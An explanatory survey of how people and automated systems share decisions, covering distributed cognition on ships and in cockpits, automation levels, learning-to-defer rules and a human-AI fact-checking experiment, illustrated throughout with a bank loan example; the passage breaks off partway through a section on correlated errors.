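# Joint Decisions by People and Automated Systems: Shared Cognition, Explanations and Accountability

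## Joint decisions as thinking spread over people and tools

A joint decision is one to which both a person and an automated system contribute information or judgement. For example, when a plumber asks her bank for £15,000 to replace a van, a scoring model (a statistical formula that the bank has fitted to past borrowers' repayment histories) estimates a 12 per cent chance of default. A loan officer then approves the loan, refuses it or asks for more papers. Radiologists who read scans with detection software and benefits caseworkers who see a risk flag on the screen make similar decisions. Researchers in cognitive science, psychology, computer science and law study how the two contributions combine, when the combination works better than either alone, and who is accountable for the outcome.

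The decision on the plumber's loan has several parts, and each can fail while the rest work. The inputs are the application form, the credit file, the bank statements and whatever the officer learns by talking to the plumber. The model was built from thousands of old accounts that the officer has never seen, and it has no access to the maintenance contract that the plumber signed last week and mentioned to the officer. The advice is the model's output, which is a probability in this case but in other systems may be a colour band or a flat "decline". An explanation may come with it, such as a list of the factors that lowered the score. Explanations are of several types and differ in what a reader can do with them. The officer then makes a judgement. The record, which the bank keeps afterwards, contains the score, the decision and, if the form has a box for it, the officer's reason for departing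 from the score. Review is any later look at the case by a supervisor, an auditor or a court, and whoever has to answer for the loan at that point relies heavily on the record.

Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the advice, whereas trust is an attitude. One can easily occur without the other. For example, an officer with forty files waiting may follow a model that he distrusts.

Augmentation means that a person working with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. Suppose that loan officers working alone sort 70 per cent of a set of test applications correctly, a model alone sorts 80 per cent correctly, and officers using the model sort 76 per cent correctly. This is augmentation without synergy, because the model helps the officers but would make fewer mistakes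 without them.

Experiments score decisions in different units, such as percentage correct, money lost or minutes spent. To compare them, researchers compute an effect size, g:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation of individual scores, pooled over both. If s is 12 points in the loan example, the officers' gain from 70 to 76 gives g = 0.5. Set the same 76 against the model's 80 and, with the same spread, g is about −0.33. So one experiment can yield a positive g for augmentation and a negative g for synergy. (In small groups the formula slightly overstates the difference, and statisticians multiply it by roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of participants. With 20 people that trims g by about 4 per cent.)

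These measures treat the officer and the model as two sources of answers. Distributed cognition instead treats a group of people and their tools, not a single mind, as the unit that remembers, computes and decides, and its founding case is a ship.

### The navigation team

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins traces *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) to a day in November 1980 that he spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship heading into Seattle. He was aboard to study the people who ran the steam plant. His earlier work, on litigation in the Trobriand Islands and on Micronesian navigators, had treated thinking mainly as an individual accomplishment shaped by culture. He wrote that shipboard navigation made him realize that such accomplishments can be joint, "not attributable to any individual".

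Charles Bazerman summarizes the procedure in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of the book. On the helicopter transport USS *Palau*, a team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position in restricted waters, usually every three minutes. On a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks the team has already picked. They line up each landmark in an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale in view, and read its bearing in degrees into the intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes each bearing in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the hoey, a protractor-like tool, to each bearing and draws a line on the chart. The ship is inside the small triangle formed by the three lines. Other sailors meanwhile take depth and radar readings for comparison.

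No one person ever follows everything that goes on. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg quotes Hutchins: "Each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, these tasks amount to computing the ship's position.

Hutchins was interested in how information changes form at each step. A direction in the world becomes a mark on a scale, then three digits, then a spoken phrase, then ink in a log, then a line at an angle on paper. Digits are easy to write down and to pass on by telephone, but they lose the sense of direction. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that bearing takers often worked like meter readers, and so passed on numbers that they could have recognised as wrong had they thought about which way they were facing. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, so many errors are found at the chart,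 one or two people after the person who made them. Two lines are enough to define a position, but the plotter draws a third as a check, since one bad bearing makes the triangle formed by the lines larger. As a simple fix, Seifert and Hutchins proposed showing the bearing taker the full circle of 360 degrees instead of a partial scale, so that he can see the number as a direction when he reads it.

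The teams that they watched on several ships made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them before anything left the team, so someone who saw only the finished plots would not have suspected how many there were. They say that to catch an error, a person must have access to it, know what a right result would look like and be paying attention. It also helps if that person looks at the number from a different angle than the one who produced it. The Navy's career ladder supplies the necessary knowledge, apparently unintentionally. Novices start by taking bearings and move up towards plotting. The data travel in the same direction, so a sailor who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches and takes no part in the computation. The evaluator might have prevented some errors by helping with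 the computation, but watching instead allows the team to detect more of the errors that remain.

A single navigator with a pair of dividers shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, works through the "three-minute rule" for finding a ship's speed. The navigator opens the dividers to span two positions plotted three minutes apart, carries the span to the yard scale, sees that it reaches the mark for 1,500 and ignores the last two zeros. The speed is 15 knots. The rule works because a ship that covers D yards in three minutes covers 20D yards in an hour, and a nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, so that

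speed in knots ≈ 20D / 2,000 = D / 100.

(With the exact nautical mile, about 2,025 yards, the answer is 14.8.) The navigator reads a label instead of doing a division. The shortcut works only for a three-minute interval, so a late fix sends the navigator back to arithmetic. The dividers also don't make anyone better at division. Bruno Latour, the sociologist of science, highlights this point in his contribution to the symposium with Keller and Bazerman. For Hutchins, a tool gives the user a different problem that calls for different abilities, rather than amplifying an ability.

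### The cockpit

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), applied the same analysis to two pilots and an instrument panel, after observing more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits. An airliner's wing suits fast flight, so to fly slowly before landing, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight, and below it the plane comes too close to a stall. Operating manuals also warn against extending the panels early, because of the load that fast air puts on them. The crew must therefore change the wing at fairly exact speeds and hold a correct landing speed, and these speeds differ from one landing to the next.

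About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel and turns to the matching page in a booklet of speed cards. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum with nothing extended, 177 with slats, 152 with slats and 15 degrees of flap, and 128 for landing with flaps at 40 degrees. He props the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of his airspeed dial to those values. With the bugs set, the pilots have little left to remember. When the aircraft slows and the needle nears the first bug, the flying pilot calls out the name of the next wing setting, and the other pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label.

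The same few speeds thus exist in several media at once, and Hutchins's account turns on how the media differ.

| Medium | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Printed speed card | Choosing the weight also chooses the speeds; either pilot can check the card at any time | The reader carries digits in mind from card to dial and may swap two of them |
| Spoken speeds | Ears are often free when eyes are busy; reading the values back exposes a mistake | The words are gone once spoken |
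| Bugs on the dial | A pilot judges by eye how near the needle is; the setting survives interruptions | The bugs carry no names, so the pilot must know which wing setting goes with each |
| The pilots' own memories | A sense of the usual speeds makes an odd value stand out | Other tasks interfere with them, and nobody can inspect them |

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, because pilots remember no better with them than without. Instead, the pilots judge whether a needle is close to a pointer. He attributes the remembering to the whole arrangement of card, voices, bugs and pilots, hence the paper's title. He also describes a useful feature that no designer had planned. Another pointer, coloured orange, marks the target speed on the final approach, and the monitoring pilot must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The pointer's base happens to be about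 ten knots wide, so if the needle touches any part of it, the speed is within limits and the pilot need not subtract anything. An engineer who had written the specification for the instrument in another airliner told Hutchins that it did not state the width of the base.

The description is careful, though Hutchins says it is somewhat stylised. He compares the cockpit with an imagined one that has no bugs, but he did not time crews or count their errors under the two arrangements. The paper therefore makes a strong case about how the work gets done and a weaker one about how much the redundancy improves safety.

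### Three kinds of distribution

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, turned these studies into a general programme for research on people and computers. The programme has two principles. First, researchers should set the boundary of what they study by the working relations among its elements, rather than stopping by default at the individual person. Second, they should count handling objects and passing representations between people as cognitive mechanisms, along with what happens inside people's heads. On that basis, the paper distinguishes three ways in which a cognitive process can be distributed, and the loan office has examples of each.

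Cognitive processes can spread across the members of a group. The officer who speaks to the plumber, the analyst who built the model and the manager who set the cut-off score all affect the result, though they may never have met. Hollan and colleagues treat social organisation as a form of cognitive architecture because it largely determines which information reaches whom. If the analyst never hears why officers override the model, the bank cannot learn from the overrides, however capable its individual staff are.

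Cognitive processes can also run between a person's mind and the materials around it. On this view, the choice to show the officer "12 per cent", an amber band or a position on a line of past applicants affects what sort of thinking he will have to do. A percentage encourages him to compare the risk with a threshold. A position among past applicants lets him see at a glance how unusual the plumber is, but may hide that a small step along the line makes a large difference to the risk.

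Lastly, processes can spread through time, so that the products of earlier events change the nature of later ones. With the speed bugs, this happens over half an hour, and with a lending model it happens over years. People chose the past loans from which the model learned and decided what counts as a default. The bank also finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her, so today's refusals leave gaps in the data for the next model.

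Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a related idea in engineering in their 1983 paper *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*. They argued that designers should stop treating the operator and the machine as two components joined by an interface, and instead design and assess the pair as one system that pursues goals and uses knowledge of its surroundings. They came to call the pair a joint cognitive system. Hutchins follows a representation from one medium to the next, while Hollnagel and Woods study control, meaning whether the pair keeps the process within bounds when something unexpected happens. In lending, this would mean asking how quickly officers and model together notice that a recession has made the old scores too generous. The two traditions have since merged. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* counts Hutchins's paper among the seminal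 works of the joint-systems approach, and calls it an advance on studies of individual pilots that still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

### Does the system think?

Many readers balk at the word "cognitive" because a bank branch does not seem to be the kind of thing that thinks. Blomberg shows that the worry is about more than wording by separating claims that are usually made together. One can hold that psychologists should study people at work as well as in laboratories, that a team with its tools carries out a computation, and that a person's thinking sometimes includes objects outside the head. None of these claims implies that the team is itself a sort of agent, with perceptions and memories of its own. Yet Hutchins attributes perception, remembering and even confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) to the navigation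 team, and he denies that such terms are only metaphors.

Blomberg argues that the approach needs the claim about agency if it is to be a theory of human cognition, and that the usual arguments for that claim are weak. One of them draws the boundary of a cognitive system around the parts that exchange information most densely. The navigation team fails that test because the telephone line between the bearing takers and the bridge is a narrow channel through the middle of the team. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that the others have told the plotter what he needed and he knows where the ship is. It seems unnecessary to add that the team knows it too.

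One reply, from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, is to use "cognition" as a technical term for whatever produces knowledge and to reserve knowing and believing for people. Mark Perry goes further and treats distributed cognition as a "representational tool for systems analysis", whose boundaries the analyst draws to suit the question. Blomberg accepts this for applied work, because someone studying a workplace and what information technology might do there can trace how representations move through it without settling whether the workplace has a mind. This modest reading is enough for joint decisions. It is also safer, because saying that "the system" decided makes it easy to lose sight of the people who have to answer for the decision.

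Blomberg tentatively suggests that group agency could make sense where a system computes with internal representations that none of its members has as a thought. Such representations are hard to find on the *Palau*, where sailors spoke or wrote nearly everything that mattered. A bank's scoring model with hundreds of learned weights looks like a better candidate, because no officer at the bank has those weights in mind in any form. Even so, this would show at most that it may be useful to explain the bank's behaviour at the level of the whole, not that the bank has a point of view.

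A sociologist raised a more fundamental objection to the method. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired Hutchins's description of navigation but argued that removing its cognitive vocabulary would lose nothing. Sociologists already had ways to describe how people on a ship's bridge coordinate their work, which raises the question of what calling the arrangement a computation adds.

The best answer to Button comes from work on the airspeed display. When manufacturers moved to digital cockpits, they replaced the round airspeed dial with a moving tape of numbers. Hollan and colleagues report that this inadvertently removed features pilots had been using, since pilots rarely think of speed as a number and mostly see where the needle stands among meaningful regions of the dial. Boeing's newest cockpit at the time, in the 737-700, went back to a picture of the old dial on a screen. In their view,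 the designers had to copy the dial because they lacked a language abstract enough to describe what it did for pilots, and so could not build the same function into a different display. The San Diego group then designed its own tape to keep those features. This answer to Button is fair but incomplete, because in 2000 the group was still proposing to test its design by recording pilots' eye movements.

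### Beyond one person and one machine

An experiment with one participant at one screen can measure reliance, augmentation and synergy with some precision because it holds constant most of what Hutchins described. It can record that an officer accepted a bad score, but not that a colleague at the next desk would have queried it or that the branch manager would have sent the file back. On the ships, individual error rates were a poor guide to the quality of the plot. Conversely, officers who each do well in the laboratory may form a branch where nobody checks anything, because each assumes that the model or the next person has done so.

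Looking at the wider unit also reveals work that a new tool removes unintentionally. If a model takes over the first sifting of applications, the bank saves the hours that junior staff spent on it. But the bank may also lose the way reviewers learned to recognize mistakes at that stage, which was by doing the junior job first. On the ships, that experience was a large part of why errors came to light. A trial that compared decisions with and without the model over one afternoon would measure the time saved but not the lost training. Lists of what people and machines each do best, a common starting point for dividing up the work, also miss such losses because they rate people and machines separately and leave out the communication between them.

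The approach gives no number to weigh against these risks. Observers can see a second pilot cross-check the bugs but not how many accidents the check prevents. Hollan and colleagues concede that field observation sometimes does not provide enough evidence for the inferences they want to draw, and they want experiments based on fieldwork findings. In a bank, researchers could vary who sees the score, when and in what form, and then count the bad loans that the branch as a whole approves.

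## Dividing the work between person and machine

The best-known list of what people and machines each do best comes from air traffic control. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, the psychologist Paul Fitts (1951) wrote that people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating, and doing many things at once. Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making*, describe the design method that grew out of the list as giving each function to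 whichever side is better at it.

Under that division, the computer does the loan office's arithmetic and the officer judges the plumber's prospects. This was sensible in 1951, but machines now do some of the work the list gave to people. The bank's scoring model derives a general rule from examples, and computers took over long-term storage decades ago. Even an updated list would have another problem, because "judgement" is too broad to assign as a single task. Deciding on a loan involves several jobs, and a bank may want to automate only some of them.

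### Stages and levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split work more finely, into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice). The designer can automate each stage to a higher or lower level. For the plumber's application, the lowest and highest levels of each stage might look like this.

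| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The officer asks for bank statements and reads them | Software pulls the credit file and the account data |
| Analysing it | The officer works out income and existing debts | A model returns a 12 per cent chance of default |
| Choosing | The officer decides, with or without a suggestion | The system approves or refuses by a cut-off score |
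| Acting | The officer writes the letter and releases the money | The system sends the letter and pays out |

For the choosing stage, they used a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At step 10 it acts without regard to the person. A bank could truthfully say at both step 5 and step 6 that an officer can stop any decision. But at step 5 the computer can't refuse the plumber until the officer approves, whereas at step 6 the refusal goes through if an officer with forty files waiting doesn't veto it in time.

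The three authors choose among the settings by first considering how each would affect the person's workload, understanding of the situation, temptation to stop checking, and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they are more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the choice itself. A bank that followed this approach might automate the paperwork almost completely but keep refusals at step 4 or 5.

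### Does automation replace a part of the work?

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that function allocation starts from a mistake, because designers assume that a machine can take over one piece of the work while the rest stays the same. In practice, people change their routines and skills around the new machine, and new tasks appear that nobody had listed. Dekker and Woods would therefore ask how people and automation can get along together, rather than who does what.

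Suppose the bank automates only the analysis stage. When the officer added up the plumber's income from her statements line by line, he would notice that one building firm paid most of her invoices. Nobody had listed this as a task, so nobody is assigned to do it once the software does the adding up. The officer must now also judge when to doubt the score, explain to the plumber a figure he did not calculate, and correct the file when the software counts a loan from her brother as income. He may also get less practice at the hard cases he still handles, an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism, that current research treats the combination of people and AI as an engineering problem and neglects the organisation around it. They set out what designers should consider, but give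 no data on which factors matter most.

Defenders of allocation schemes can fairly reply that Parasuraman and his co-authors already considered how automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Their abstract says so, and their main criteria concern those changes. The bank also has to decide who does what, because somebody must configure the software either to send refusal letters or to hold them. The programmer can't settle that by asking "How do we get along?" The scheme at least makes the options explicit, so the bank can try two of them and compare.

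The objection is right only that officers' performance before the model arrived doesn't show how well they will do with it. The bank therefore has to measure their performance with the model in place, which matters a good deal when it divides the work by case.

### Passing on the difficult cases

The four stages treat every application alike. A bank could also let the model decide the clear applications and send the rest to an officer. Xiong and colleagues cite a chest X-ray system that works this way. An algorithm gives a probability of disease, and a person checks the outputs with lower confidence. However, low confidence alone isn't enough to decide which images a person should check, because the person may do even worse on them.

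Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive a better one. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the classifier or a human expert gives the final answer. The combined error rate is

P(classifier answers and is wrong) + P(expert answers and is wrong).

To make this as small as possible, the system should defer on a case whenever

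P(classifier's best answer is right | case) ≤ P(expert is right | case).

If the model gives an applicant an 88 per cent chance of repaying, and officers are right about such applicants 80 per cent of the time, the model should decide. If it gives only a 55 per cent chance and officers are right 70 per cent of the time, an officer should decide. But if officers are right about those applicants no more than half the time, the model should decide even at 55 per cent.

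An expert's time also costs money. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed charge β to the loss for each consultation. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 whoever makes it, the classifier should defer only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least β.

Mozannar and Sontag show why training the classifier and rejector together can work better than building the classifier first and adding the rejector afterwards. In a banking version of their example, officers judge shopkeepers perfectly and tradespeople badly. A simple model fitted to all applicants compromises between the two groups and may suit neither, whereas a model that can leave the shopkeepers to the officers can fit the tradespeople better. Their method gives the program one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training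 raises the output for the correct answer on every example, and raises the "defer" output only on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs become proportional to the probabilities in the rule, so choosing the largest output follows the rule.

In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system got 70.1 per cent right, against 62.3 per cent for a system that compared separately trained confidence scores. In another test, the expert's answers came from labels that real people had given to the same images, and 95.2 per cent of them were right. The expert and the machine together got 96.3 per cent right. The machine answered about half of the images and got 99.2 per cent of those right.

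A system that divides decisions between a model and a person can treat groups more unequally than either does alone. One study measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive or hateful than other tweets were. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a system chose between the two by comparing confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.449, and the study's own method did not reduce it significantly. A bank that has audited its model and its loan officers separately therefore still has to audit the combination.

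Later research, cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), has extended the approach to several experts, missing expert labels and limits on workload. But the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments were all simulated, and a simulated expert answers the same way whichever cases the machine has already decided. Dekker and Woods reject the assumption that people would do the same. A loan officer who knows that the model has already approved the safe applicants will expect more defaults among the remaining files, and may work harder or less hard on them.

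### Measuring what people do with a probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; current version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure how accurate people are after seeing a machine's output. The machine gives a calibrated probability x that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, so that, for example, the answer is yes in 70 per cent of all cases marked 0.7. They define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing x.

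A machine working alone would say yes when x is above one half and no when it is below, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To maximise accuracy, the designer should therefore automate a case when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and give it to a person otherwise. Take applicants with a 12 per cent chance of default. If the bank approves them all automatically, 88 per cent of those decisions turn out well. Suppose that officers who see the figure refuse some of these applicants on a hunch and end up right 84 per cent of the time. Then V(0.12) is 0.84, and the bank would make fewer mistakes without them. (This counts a bad loan and a lost good customer as equally serious, which no bank would, but the method allows for other objectives.)

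Someone who used all the information rationally would never fall below the line, since copying the machine is enough to achieve max(x, 1 − x). On accuracy alone, therefore, automation is worthwhile only where people use the machine's output poorly.

The designer can also use V to decide how much to tell people about the cases they do get. The designer could report the exact probability for each case, or the average for a group of cases. The calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on this average, whatever the mix of cases behind it. Exact reporting is then best if V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl). In the experiment described below, the estimates of V were 0.73 at x = 0.24, 0.64 at x = 0.57 and 0.79 at x = 0.81. A batch with 42 per cent of its cases at 0.24 and 58 per cent at 0.81 averages 0.57. People would get about 76 per cent of this batch right if they saw the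 exact figures, but 64 per cent if they saw only "0.57". V could have another shape if a confident figure led people to stop making an effort, and withholding some of the machine's information would then improve their accuracy.

### The fact-checking experiment

Participants recruited online in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65 per cent of the nearly 42,000 statements in the database were true. For each statement, participants saw a link to a Google search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, of the probability that the statement was true. They then used a slider to give their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

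In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the machine's probability. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, while the machine alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. When the machine's probability was 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss, people got 62 per cent right. But when its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had copied it.

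Agarwal and colleagues used this estimate of V to forecast the accuracy of different policies. In September 2024, they tested five of these policies on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Forecast from the first stage | Result in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine settles cases below 0.33 and above 0.69; people judge the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
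| Machine settles slightly more cases; people judge the rest without seeing its probability for each | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three values (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything and know only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five results lie within 1.6 percentage points of the forecasts, which is impressive, but slightly less so than it looks. The 73.5 per cent is not a forecast from V, because the first stage had already run that policy. Under the two policies with automation, participants never saw the cases that the machine decided. The researchers used the machine's expected accuracy for those cases in both the forecasts and the results, so part of the agreement is automatic. The three-value policy is a harder test because it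 showed people probabilities that differed from the machine's actual figure for the statement, and the forecasts were still close at each of the three values. The largest error came when people saw no machine probability. They did better than forecast, probably because statements on which the machine was confident were also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption behind V does not allow for.

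People who saw the machine's exact probability on every case did better than people who worked without it (68.9 per cent) but not better than the machine alone (73.3 per cent), so there was augmentation but no synergy. The best policy did produce synergy, beating the machine alone by 1.6 points. Almost all of that gain came from sending each case to the better judge, whether person or machine. Telling people the machine's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people had to judge every case, the same information added 3.5 points, and the three coarse values worked as well as exact figures.

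Asking people for their view first would not have helped much either. A fitted statistical rule that combined each participant's stated probability with the machine's reached 75.3 per cent, hardly better than the best policy. The researchers did not test arrangements such as independent judgements with a tie-breaker.

### Why people did worse than the machine's own advice

People may fail to follow good advice because they think too little of it or too much of themselves. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the machine's probability x with the evidence they had gathered themselves, which the researchers also expressed as a calibrated probability, s. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combined the two in the same way. In its simplest form, the fitted rule for a participant's answer p is

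log odds(p) = 0.8 × log odds(x) + 1.6 × log odds(s),

where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. With independent sources, both weights should be 1. Imagine, to keep the sum simple, that true and false statements are equally common. A participant's own search points to "true" with 70 per cent probability, and the machine gives 20 per cent. Weights of 1 yield 37 per cent, so the right answer is "false". The fitted weights yield 56 per cent, so the participant answers "true".

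So the participants gave the machine's predictions nearly the weight they deserved, but greatly overrated their own evidence. Using a more flexible version of the rule, the researchers calculated that removing the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing the neglect of the machine would raise it by only 0.1. The raw answers are consistent with this overconfidence, since 29 per cent of the statements that participants marked as certainly false were true. Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the machine's prediction was certain than when it was 50 per cent, but this reduced the quality of their own evidence only modestly.

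It is unclear whether loan officers would behave like this. An earlier study of radiologists, led by Agarwal, found the reverse. The radiologists gave the machine a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The bank would need to know whether its officers distrust the model or are overconfident, because the first group might learn from seeing the model's record, but the second need to see their own.

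A cruder remedy is to exaggerate the machine's probability so that people adjust their own estimates enough. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7 per cent if people kept taking the figures at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would be 73.3 per cent, slightly below the 73.5 per cent achieved with unexaggerated figures.

### What a better machine changes

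GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. They gave the model web access and used a sample of 5,000 statements. They recruited no new participants and assumed that V had stayed the same.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
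| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one statement in seven, but they would add almost nothing to overall accuracy, because on most of those statements they are only slightly more accurate than the machine. Letting them judge every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

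Even the small remaining gain may be an overestimate. In the original experiment people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and participants reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of statements. Access to these sources may explain much of their advantage on the uncertain cases. If a capable model is still uncertain about a statement after searching the web, a person with the same search engine is likely to find it hard too, so the old V probably overstates how well people would do on it. The labels also complicate the estimate. When the researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, they found the database wrong or ambiguous in 12.

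These results measure accuracy on politically neutral statements with an agreed answer, but some reasons for keeping a person involved have little to do with accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make the final decision, possibly even in fact-checking, and in some fields the law requires human oversight. A refused applicant may want to make her case to someone who has the authority to change the decision and is accountable for it. On contested political claims, people disagree about the correct verdict, so there is no agreed measure of accuracy by which to prefer the machine.

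Other reasons do concern accuracy, but in conditions the experiment did not include. The loan officer knows about the plumber's maintenance contract, which no web search would find. The bank can find out whether such knowledge outweighs the officers' errors only by estimating V with its own officers and applicants. The rule for automating also depends on the probabilities staying calibrated. In a recession, a 12 per cent risk may rise to 20 per cent months before the missed payments show up in the data, and if the bank divided its files the way the calculation for Sol divides the statements, its officers would no longer be reading 86 per cent of the files.

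## Combining a human judgement with a machine's

A bank can divide its files between officers and a model, so that each file gets one judgement, or it can collect both judgements on every file and combine them. The second judgement often adds nothing, for reasons that simple arithmetic can explain.

### An officer at 70 per cent and a model at 80

Suppose a loan officer is right about 70 per cent of applicants and a model is right about 80 per cent. Each answers yes or no. Their errors are independent, meaning that the officer is no more likely to be wrong about an applicant when the model is wrong. Each is also equally reliable on every application. Then

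P(both right) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

P(only the model right) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

P(only the officer right) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

P(both wrong) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The officer and the model agree on 62 per cent of files, and when they agree they are right about 90 per cent of the time (0.56/0.62), which is better than either manages alone. The bank has to choose between them only on the other 38 per cent, where the model is right 63 per cent of the time (0.24/0.38). The best rule is therefore to follow the model whenever they disagree. This means the bank follows the model on every file, so it is right 80 per cent of the time and the officer's opinion never changes a decision.

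It has, however, sorted the files into one group with 90 per cent right answers and another with 63 per cent. To gain from this, the bank needs more information about the files in the second group, such as a sign of who is more reliable on a particular file, or another judgement.

### Confidence that varies by case

Suppose the officer feels sure about half of the files and is right on 90 per cent of those, but on only 50 per cent of the rest. His average is still 70 per cent. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time in both halves, the bank can follow the officer when he is sure and the model when he is not, and be right on

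0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85 per cent

of files. Neither the officer nor the model has become more accurate. But if the officer were right on 78 per cent of the files he felt sure about and 62 per cent of the others, the bank should still ignore him, because even at his best he would not match the model.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, name two conditions for a gain from combining judgements. Each member's confidence must be calibrated, so that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, and the members must make different errors. In one test, 171 experts and three language models had to tell the abstract of a published neuroscience study from a copy with altered results. The models were more accurate, but adding an expert's answer improved every combination of models when a statistical formula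 weighted each answer by confidence. Without the confidence ratings, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. In a second test, on distorted photographs with 16 possible answers, adding a person improved the result whether or not the formula used confidence.

The language models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that did not outperform the experts by too much, because a model that is never wrong cannot be improved by adding a human's judgement. A formula combined the judgements, so the experts never had to decide how much to trust a machine.

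The reliability of a judgement can depend on the answer given as well as on the case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If only one has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent, because healthy patients are so numerous. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83 per cent. A hospital that treats only when the disease is more likely than not would never treat on one flag alone, but it would treat when both flag the disease.

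### Overlapping errors

The doctor and the machine in that example must draw on different evidence. But a loan officer and a model usually read the same credit file, so an old debt recorded by mistake will mislead both. Suppose both are right on 66 per cent of files and both are wrong on 16 per cent. Overall, the officer is still right on 70 per cent of files and the model on 80 per cent.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
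|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 66% |
| Only the model right | 24% | 14% |
| Only the officer right | 14% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 16% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 90% | 80% |
| Disagreements in which the model is right | 63% | 78% |

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between the two sets of errors. With error rates e₁ and e₂, it is

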